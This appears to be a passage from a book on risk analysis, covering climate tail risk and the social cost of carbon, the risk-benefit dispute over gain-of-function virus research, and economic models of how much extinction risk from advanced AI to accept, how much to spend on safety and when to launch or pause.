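In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner of the London School of Economics sorted the criticisms and rejected most of them. Some economists had pointed out that an infinite value for the first dollar saved doesn't justify unlimited saving. If people today could pass on 1 percent of their consumption with certainty, future people would never have less than that, and the next dollar saved would have a finite value. Millner answered that no climate policy offers such certainty, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. Others had argued from physics that the planet can warm only so much by any given date. Millner thought they might well be right but argued that consumption could still fall to zero at a temperature within that limit.

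Millner accepted only the criticism about the value of an extra dollar. He recommended a utility function in which this value levels off as consumption approaches zero. A parameter controls the leveling. In his example, raising it from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of a guaranteed future dollar by a factor of about 100 million, while raising it further made little difference. Millner regarded the choice of parameter as an ethical question about how bad a collapse would be for society. He also showed that asking individuals may not settle this question, because a few extremely cautious people can make the total utility for society unlimited even if each person's own utility has a limit.

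All three critics therefore rightly deny that an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable, and Weitzman drops that premise too when he adds his floor. Nordhaus also disputes how fat the tail is, with less success. The remaining disagreement is about how bad the worst outcomes are compared with ordinary losses, and the dismal theorem is most useful for showing how much depends on this.

The two sides had moved closer by 2011. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he had used. Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), found no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis, and agreed that extreme events need careful attention. A low probability is no reason to ignore them. Climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its chance is below 5 percent. Quiggin (2018),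 in *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter*, noted that most of the events people insure against, such as car crashes, are also that unlikely.

### Choosing by the worst case

If experts can't agree on the probabilities of climate outcomes, a government can choose a policy without using probabilities. The simplest rule is maximin, choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Suppose strict climate policy costs 3 percent of income whatever happens, while lax policy costs nothing if the climate proves mild and 40 percent if it proves severe. Under maximin, the government chooses the strict policy. If it maximized expected income instead, it would choose the strict policy only if the chance of a severe outcome were above 7.5 percent.

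Maximin would still select the strict policy if that chance were one in a billion, or if the policy cost 39 percent of income. The result also depends on which outcomes are listed. Weitzman asked how the fat tail of climate change compares with those of the proposed remedies, such as nuclear power or deliberately cooling the planet. Adding a disaster that costs 50 percent of income to the strict policy's possible outcomes would make maximin select the lax policy, however far-fetched the disaster.

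Cass Sunstein, who had defended cost-benefit analysis in the dispute over arsenic, argued in 2020 that maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. He thought it can make sense when the worst case is very bad and fairly likely, when the worst case is unlikely but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost, when the distribution has a fat tail, or when regulators cannot assign any probabilities. He added that the rule is much less attractive when removing the danger is very expensive or means giving up very large benefits.

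An ordinary expected-value calculation already supports preventing the worst case when it is likely enough or bad enough to justify the cost. Maximin adds a reason to act only when the probabilities are unknown, and for climate change they are only partly unknown. Scientists can usefully estimate the probability of 3°C of warming, but they know much less about the probability that 6°C would destroy the world economy. A strict policy that costs 3 percent of income is a reasonable precaution against that possibility, but one that costs 39 percent needs some evidence that the danger is real.

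### Looking for where a plan fails

Researchers led by Robert Lempert at RAND, a policy research institute in California, developed a less drastic method called robust decision making, which they described in a 2003 book. Analysts start with a plan and simulate it in thousands of plausible futures without first deciding how likely each one is. They then look for conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan to handle them, and test it again. Officials consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify paying for the better plan. This is the break-even question applied to a set of futures instead of a single event.

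The U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, with RAND's help, used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures up to 2060. One kind of failure was that Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level.

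Lake Mead was in danger of failing if the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters) and the driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. Demand mattered less than the analysts might have expected. Officials could therefore watch the river's flow instead of arguing about which climate model to believe. The warning was sound, because the river has averaged roughly 12.5 million acre-feet a year since 2000, and Lake Mead had fallen to about 1,040 feet by July 2022.

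The Bureau then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, water recycling and desalination. One package favored technically reliable measures, and another favored those that did little environmental harm. Simulations can show how often each package fails, but not how much damage to a river's wildlife is worth accepting for a more secure water supply. They also can't determine whether farms, cities or tribes should give up water first, or justify counting 1,000 feet as failure and 1,010 as success.

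Counting the failures can also bring probabilities back in unnoticed, because it weights each method by how many sequences it happened to produce. Of the 1,959 flow sequences, 1,244 came directly from a tree-ring reconstruction of past flows, and only 112 came from climate models. A plan that fails in all the climate-model sequences and no others fails in less than 6 percent of the futures, but someone who thinks the climate models are the best guide should expect it to fail.

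### The official cost of a ton of carbon

US agencies have still needed a single number. In 2007 a federal appeals court told the government that the value of reducing carbon emissions was "certainly not zero." Officials from several agencies then worked out a social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The central figures below are in the dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the change between them.

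| Year | Dollars per ton | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 | Worldwide damage, discounted at 3 percent |
| 2017 | 1 to 7 | Damage within the United States only, at 7 and 3 percent |
| 2021 | 51 | Worldwide damage, at 3 percent |
| 2023 | 190 | EPA's estimate: worldwide damage, at 2 percent, with newer climate and damage studies |
| 2025 | none for most purposes | The White House told agencies to stop using a figure unless the law plainly required one |

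The drop in 2017 happened because the first Trump administration stopped counting damage in other countries and added a higher discount rate, not because of new climate science. Counting only damage in the United States is defensible if an agency's duty is only to the people who pay for its rules. But American emissions warm every country, and if each government ignores the harm it does abroad, all of them will cut emissions too little, including those whose emissions harm Americans.

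EPA's estimate of $190 used the Ramsey formula with δ at 0.2 percent and e at 1.24, much closer to Stern's values than to Nordhaus's. That estimate corresponds to a discount rate of 2 percent. The estimate was $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $150 a ton would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 2 percent but fail at 2.5 percent.

In January 2025, the second Trump administration dissolved the group that produced the government-wide figures, and in May it issued its instruction to agencies. The administration objected that the estimates were too uncertain and too political. They are very uncertain, but leaving out the value in practice means counting it as zero, as with EPA's decision on fine particles, and almost none of the published estimates support a value of zero.

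## The risk-benefit analysis of gain-of-function virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. Most of it endangers nobody. But in 2011 the public learned that scientists had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between laboratory animals. Supporters hoped that such experiments would help health officials recognize a dangerous virus in nature before it caused a pandemic. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape and cause one.

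On October 17, 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause was meant to last while experts weighed the risks against the benefits. Governments rarely stop research to wait for a formal analysis. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to do the analysis. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised on its design and would then recommend a policy. In May 2015, the board unanimously approved a framework for the study (NSABB, 2015).

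### Forty million times apart

Two months into the pause, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) argued that the most dangerous experiments should stop. It strongly supported other research on deadly pathogens, almost all of which carries little or no risk of an epidemic.

Their estimate began with four infections that US high-containment laboratories had reported between 2004 and 2010, over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. They put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 5 to 60 percent. These figures give each laboratory a yearly chance of causing a pandemic of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800. If the virus then infects 24 to 38 percent of the world's population and kills 1 to 60 percent of those infected, the expected number of deaths is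 roughly 1,700 to 1.9 million per laboratory-year. The top figure uses the worst value at every step, an approach van Dantzig had thought too pessimistic when he analyzed dikes.

Ron Fouchier, a Rotterdam virologist whose experiments had helped start the controversy, replied that this ignored his laboratory's precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) calculated that with ten people working there, an infection would spread to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is about 40 million times lower than his critics'. The table breaks this difference into its parts and gives the answers from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

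| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reported infections with viruses, and only ten staff | 14-fold | The record is too short to show a much lower rate |
| Better containment and training | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3-fold | The 0.2 percent already reflects vaccination in many laboratories |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5-fold | The 0.2 percent already reflects prompt treatment too |
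| A treated worker passes on less virus | 100-fold | Probably 5- to 8-fold, if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | No data support the number |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2-fold | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's statistical point about the short record is that even with no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, which is hardly lower than their own figure. They also cited government laboratories where three people became infected in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, a rate of about 1 percent per person per year of full-time work.

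A more basic flaw in Fouchier's calculation is that most of his safeguards fail together. Quarantine and prompt treatment work only if someone notices the exposure. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. Fouchier estimates that treatment and quarantine cut the risk of spread 10,000-fold. But if one infection in twenty goes unnoticed, they can't cut it more than twentyfold, however well they work in the other nineteen cases. As with the collider reports, the tiny probability is conditional on the safety argument being sound.

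Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that risk estimates should give some credit for extra precautions, and left impartial assessors to decide how much. If an assessor accepts Fouchier's tenfold reduction for containment and an eightfold reduction for treatment, the expected toll is between about 20 and 24,000 deaths per laboratory-year, provided the virus is as dangerous as his critics assumed. This is much lower than their estimate, but it is not negligible.

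### What Gryphon measured

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, divides the eight-month project he led into three tasks. His team at Gryphon modeled accidents quantitatively, from laboratory mistake to infection to outbreak. It treated deliberate misuse only semi-quantitatively, because data on past accidents are little help in predicting how often a thief or saboteur will strike. It assessed the benefits separately. The team never combined the results into one sum, so its report has no figure for net benefit.

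The accident model compared modified viruses with unmodified ones to estimate how much a given change would add to the risk that laboratories already ran. Analysts could not reliably estimate the total risk, because nobody knew how often laboratory workers make mistakes or how often a mistake leads to an infection. But many of the errors in an absolute estimate cancel out in a comparison. For example, if analysts overestimate the rate of spills tenfold for both viruses, the ratio between their risks stays the same.

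Gryphon found that many of the changes it examined added little to the risk of working with the original virus, but a few added a great deal, especially those that made a virus spread more easily among people. These comparisons were useful for deciding which experiments needed the closest oversight, but not for deciding whether to do them, because the number of deaths a change adds depends on how risky the original virus was. A change that makes a virus ten times as risky to work with adds 0.09 expected deaths a year if the original virus causes 0.01, and 900 if it causes 100.

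A relative estimate also depends on what the analyst compares the virus with. In February 2016, Casagrande put comparison with the 1918 pandemic flu strain on the agenda for a meeting at the National Academies. That strain killed tens of millions of people, so a modified virus may look only slightly worse next to it, though the same virus could look very dangerous next to a seasonal flu strain.

Some absolute figures can still be drawn from the report. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it suggested a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in this kind of US research would cause a global pandemic. It also suggested that a laboratory outbreak of an unmodified flu virus could kill 4 to 80 million people, and that deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. Multiplying the two ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from accidents,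 so even the most thorough study of the subject leaves a thousandfold range.

Outsiders had little chance to check how Gryphon reached its results. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained that the draft was a thousand pages long and that readers had less than a month to comment. The panels that reviewed the arsenic analysis had months. Klotz examined only the chapter on accidents.

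### Why the benefits resisted measurement

An experiment on a virus can save lives only if someone uses the result to improve a vaccine or spot a threat earlier, officials act on it, and a pandemic comes along in which their action matters. This may take decades, and other research contributes at every step. Gryphon Scientific therefore gathered much of its evidence through interviews. Its *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) includes questions for people who track flu viruses and assess their pandemic risk. These people can explain how they use a finding, but they can hardly say how many deaths it will prevent.

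Scientists at the CDC reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia because viruses there had features that gain-of-function experiments had linked to easier spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that no one knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than average, so no one could tell whether the trips had done any good.

They also found that the risks and benefits depend on the same uncertain assumption. If only a quarter of the viruses made dangerous to laboratory animals are also dangerous to people, the risk of an accident falls to a quarter, but health officials who rely on the experiments will target the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier could not easily argue that his viruses were probably harmless to people and also that they showed which natural viruses to fear. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because an unreliable warning can still be worth having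 when a pandemic could kill millions, but the same doubt should lower the estimates of both risk and benefit.

Break-even analysis would have helped here. Natural pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, by Fouchier's count. If each kills 10 million people on average, a figure assumed only for illustration, they cause about 330,000 deaths a year. The research would have to reduce that toll by one part in 4,000 to offset 80 expected deaths a year from accidents, and by almost a quarter to offset 80,000. Research might well achieve the first reduction, but the second would take an extraordinary success. Including deaths from misuse would double both required reductions.

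The decision may therefore depend more on the accident rate, which researchers can study, than on a precise value for the benefits. They could observe how often trained workers spill, mislabel or fail to disinfect something, and test how much virus escapes when they do. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) called for such research in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, after finishing the Gryphon study. The research would cost very little compared with the value of knowing which end of a thousandfold range is closer to the truth.

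### Safer ways to the same knowledge

On the options view, an experiment's benefits are only those that a less dangerous project would not provide. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew a similar condition from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments on people that came out of the Nazi doctors' trial. Proposed alternatives included computer models, studies of viruses found in nature, experiments with weakened strains, and work on vaccines that protect against many strains.

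Suppose the risky research would cut pandemic deaths by 1 percent, and a safer program at the same cost would cut them by 0.9 percent. With 330,000 deaths a year, the risky research would save 3,300 lives, but if the government can fund only one program, choosing the risky one saves just 330 more lives than choosing the safer one. Gryphon compared the research with alternatives for each type of benefit. It found that some uses had no good substitute, notably producing flu strains that grow well enough to manufacture vaccine. For other uses, safer methods could supply part of the same knowledge. The case for gain-of-function methods was therefore strongest for fairly routine work, while critics mainly wanted to stop the creation of new pandemic viruses.

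NIH commissioned a separate ethical review from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. In *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), he discusses the argument that extra risk needs extra benefit to justify it. He proposes judging a study by several principles, including whether its benefits are proportionate to its risks, whether people share both fairly, and whether the decision process is democratic and involves other countries. He considers a study more acceptable the better it satisfies these principles.

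The risks and benefits of gain-of-function research are hard to share fairly. A pandemic that began in an American laboratory would spread to countries that had no say in the research, and the poorest would probably be the last to receive any vaccine the research helped to produce. A comparison of total deaths leaves out this unequal distribution. Hansson's criterion requires that everyone exposed to the risk gain, which is doubtful here.

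### From the analysis to the 2017 policy

NSABB finished its recommendations on May 24, 2016. It concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies were risky enough to need additional oversight, and that some research should not go ahead because its benefits don't justify its risks. It recommended a special review before funding any study likely to create a pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review process that December, and NIH then ended the pause.

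The 2017 policy followed Gryphon's analysis in concentrating on a few experiments and letting the rest continue. It also covered any pathogen with the two dangerous traits instead of a list of named viruses. But many of its conditions predated the analysis. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists earlier HHS criteria, which already required that no safer method could answer the same question.

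HHS reviewers had to decide whether a study's benefits justified its risks, but the policy gave them no figure to compare with either. According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, journalists revealed in January 2019 that HHS had approved new experiments without telling the public or describing how it made the decisions. Critics of the nuclear waste site selection could at least compare the choice with a published ranking, but after 2017 critics of gain-of-function research could not tell whether anyone had used the thousand-page general analysis to evaluate a particular experiment.

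### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 ban

A stricter policy, issued in 2024, was about to take effect when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 in May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required officials to replace the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on July 20, 2026. It cites no estimate of how likely an accident is or how many lives the research might save.

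The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has "a substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a biological agent that spreads more easily. Research that might produce such an outcome is allowed only after a single independent body checks that it doesn't fall under the ban. The scientists and their institution must first write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The suspension remains in force until agencies issue their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the reviews.

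This is more open than the 2017 arrangements. The government has to name the members of the review body, who must have no conflicts of interest, and the body has to report on its recommendations every year. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that the policy doesn't apply to them. However, the people applying for the grant still provide the risk-benefit assessment.

A footnote to the ban says that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm, so the ban isn't the fixed limit on risk it appears to be. The policy doesn't define how much benefit is enough or how large a "substantial" risk is. An experiment could easily count as too dangerous on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, but on Fouchier's it would be safer than almost anything people do. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some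 supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, transparent criteria.

Opponents of the ban think it ignores the harm of stopping the research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which warns that the policy defines the research so broadly that it will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. In August 2026 Baruch Fischhoff, who co-wrote *Acceptable Risk*, joined the epidemiologist Ian Lipkin in defending gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun*. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) accused them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the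 dangerous kind helping to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

Under cost-benefit analysis, research with a small chance of preventing millions of deaths can be worthwhile even if it has produced nothing yet. But supporters then need evidence other than past successes to show how large that chance is, and Gryphon's analysis did not quantify it.

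## Economic models of AI risk, safety spending and pace

Gryphon's analysts never combined the risks and benefits of virus research in a single calculation. Economists have done so for advanced AI, using models small enough to work through by hand. They count faster economic growth and cures for disease as benefits, and human extinction as the harm. Extinction could happen if people lost control of an AI system more capable than they are, or if someone used one to make a weapon. Nobody has measured the main inputs, so the results are only as reliable as the guesses used, but anyone can change a guess and see how the answer changes.

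### When to stop

One of the simplest models comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. He published a later version in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability d of killing everyone. After T years,

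consumption = c₀ × exp(gT)

chance of survival = exp(−dT)

where c₀ is consumption today. A society that survives keeps its higher consumption forever.

To compare the gain with the risk, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption and calls it v. A VSL of $10 million, for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, comes to $250,000 a year. Average American consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption, while the risk costs the equivalent of d times v. Society should therefore keep the AI running until

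v = g/d

Suppose g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent. The first year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption at a cost equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, so it is worth having. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. When v reaches 10, use of the AI should stop.

How long that takes depends on how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. This is measured by e, the exponent in OMB's income weights and the Ramsey formula. If e is 1, utility is logarithmic and v rises with the logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 then takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, because exp(4) is about 55. If consumption grows 10 percent a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three.

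The last column below follows from the same formulas.

| e | Rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 12% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% | 0.7% |

Even in the first row, the gamble raises expected utility by only 12 percent, because the chance of extinction cancels most of the gain from being 55 times as rich. Small errors in the inputs can therefore reverse the decision. If d is 2 percent instead of 1, g/d falls to 5, which is below v, and society should never start the AI. The break-even value of d is about 1.7 percent. Jones calls his values for d "completely made up," so with logarithmic utility the model can support either accepting a one in three chance of extinction or never starting the AI.

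### More money or longer lives

When e is above 1, there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. With e at 2 and today's life scored at 6, a life with infinite consumption scores only 7. Jones applied this to very powerful AI in a second model. There, society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and all the extinction risk comes at that moment. If society declines, consumption still grows at 2 percent a year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

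| e | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Going from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk of losing everything (about 14 percent). But ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of that gain without AI, so the gain from AI justifies only half that risk, or 7.1 percent.

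Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than extra money does, because in this model additional years of life don't lose value the way additional dollars do. In the last column, the yearly death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and the 1 percent death rate acts like a further discount, for a total of 2 percent. Halving the death rate cuts the total to 1.5 percent and makes the future worth a third more, which justifies a 25 percent risk of losing it even if nobody gets any richer.

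Giving the future much more weight, through a lower discount rate, cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings only wealth, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate. These figures assume that e is 2 and consumption is infinite. The 91 percent figure is hard to believe, and it depends on comparing building AI now with never building it. Suppose humanity would last a million years and could build the same AI fifty years later. Waiting would then lose only 0.005 percent of the years in which people could enjoy longer lives, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by even one in 20,000.

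Jones acknowledges that safety work may lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't go any lower. His first model leaves this out because it holds the risk, d, constant. If d is 2 percent today and five years of research would cut it to 1 percent, a society with logarithmic utility should wait and then run the AI for 40 years. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported that his results for the best length of a pause were wrong because of a coding error, and that with the corrected code, pausing is better in some of those cases.

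Another assumption is that society makes one decision together, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if." People with the same utility function would still disagree if their consumption differed. With e at 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption relative to the American average. Someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should accept less than 0.8 percent. No single worldwide level of risk can suit both, and nobody can compensate the losers after an extinction.

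### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, this comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people alive today.

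Justin Wolfers, an economist and friend of Jones, reports in his newsletter Platypus Economics that Jones is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Both papers predate the move.

Jones compares this spending with the response to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. But 1.3 million Americans died anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how many deaths giving up that output prevented or the cost of preventing each one. Jones sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

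How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If x is total spending over the decade, in years of GDP, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ

Jones chose these figures without any evidence on how well safety spending works. His results are below.

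| Case | Best spending each year (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

He also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent and the other uncertain inputs varied widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it, and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them.

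These figures fail a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, but lowering the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent is worth only about $33,000 to each person at $10 million per life. The problem seems to be that Jones's formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as only one. When the full cost is included, the first dollar spent in his main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same formula and have the same problem.

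The argument from the VSL still holds, but it justifies safety spending only if the spending reduces risk enough. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade would cost each person $8,500, so the program would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points to break even. If the risk is 1 percent, that means removing about a twelfth of it. On Jones's assumption about effectiveness, the program would remove only about a thirtieth. Counting one future generation, as he does in the last row, triples the value of preventing extinction, and the program's benefits then narrowly exceed its cost.

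The conclusion therefore depends on the return to safety spending, and Jones's assumption may greatly understate how much risk the first dollars would remove. It implies that spending 1 percent of a year's GDP, close to $300 billion for the United States, would remove less than 1 percent of the removable risk. Wolfers estimates that airbags save a life for every $1.2 million spent, well below the VSL, and he can estimate this because people survive crashes every year. Safety researchers have no such record of catastrophes avoided. A government could still start with a much smaller program and use its results to decide whether to spend hundreds of billions.

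Society probably can't leave the decision to AI companies, since most of the people a catastrophe would kill are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models how long to wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Going without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and it might cure most of what kills them.

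In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once then increases their expected lifespan if the chance p that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or p below 97 percent. This number is very sensitive to its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. With the original 1,400 years and a discount rate of 3 percent, it would be about 44 percent.

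A choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out waiting while safety research lowers the risk. At a life expectancy of 40 years, waiting a year means that about 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. Suppose the risk of launching is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of one-tenth, which far exceeds the 2.5 percent loss. The gain shrinks every year, and eventually the deaths outweigh it. The table applies this reasoning to Bostrom's undiscounted model.

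| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk is now 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |

The wait is shorter when research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and if research halves the risk every year, the risk soon becomes small.

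Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly instead of its weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. This works only if an unreleased system is fairly safe to keep and its developer actually pauses. His version with safety tests is more persuasive, because the developer launches soon if the tests go well and keeps working if they don't. The tests in his model can usually separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

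He also lists ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful developers, or into the military if there is an exemption for national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends.

The most fundamental objection is that these results count only people who are already alive. Bostrom adopts that restriction openly, and in 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even very long delays can be right when they reduce the risk of extinction. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set the wider analysis aside to keep the paper from getting longer, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unconvinced, and in *Full Speed Ahead* he calls the paper a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present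 circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy by itself, but a reader who remembers only the 97 percent figure could easily miss that.

Even people who care only about themselves may disagree about when to launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a later one. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers should accept even more risk, although they would die in a catastrophe too. This is a reason not to treat a developer's willingness to risk its own staff as evidence that a launch is good for everyone.

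### The proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), he argued that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could give developers a year or two more for safety work. They would use the time to align models (make them pursue the goals their developers intend), understand what happens inside them, and test them. He thought current models had made this research far more productive than it was a few years earlier.

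The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published more specific proposals in August. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes four options. A government could temporarily stop companies from improving their most capable models and let them use all their computing power to serve customers. It could require minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could require companies to do their AI research with models at least nine months old. Or it could set a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

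If three companies each stayed exactly at the ceiling of one percent a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30 percent in a year. In Jones's second model, with e at 2 and 10 percent growth, society should accept a total risk of at most 4.9 percent, which the three companies would reach in less than two months. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be 29 percent, which they would reach in a little over eleven months.

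### A ceiling and a deadline

Slowing down has its own downside if a rival keeps going. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a government can promise both to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay each new level of capability by no more than twelve months.

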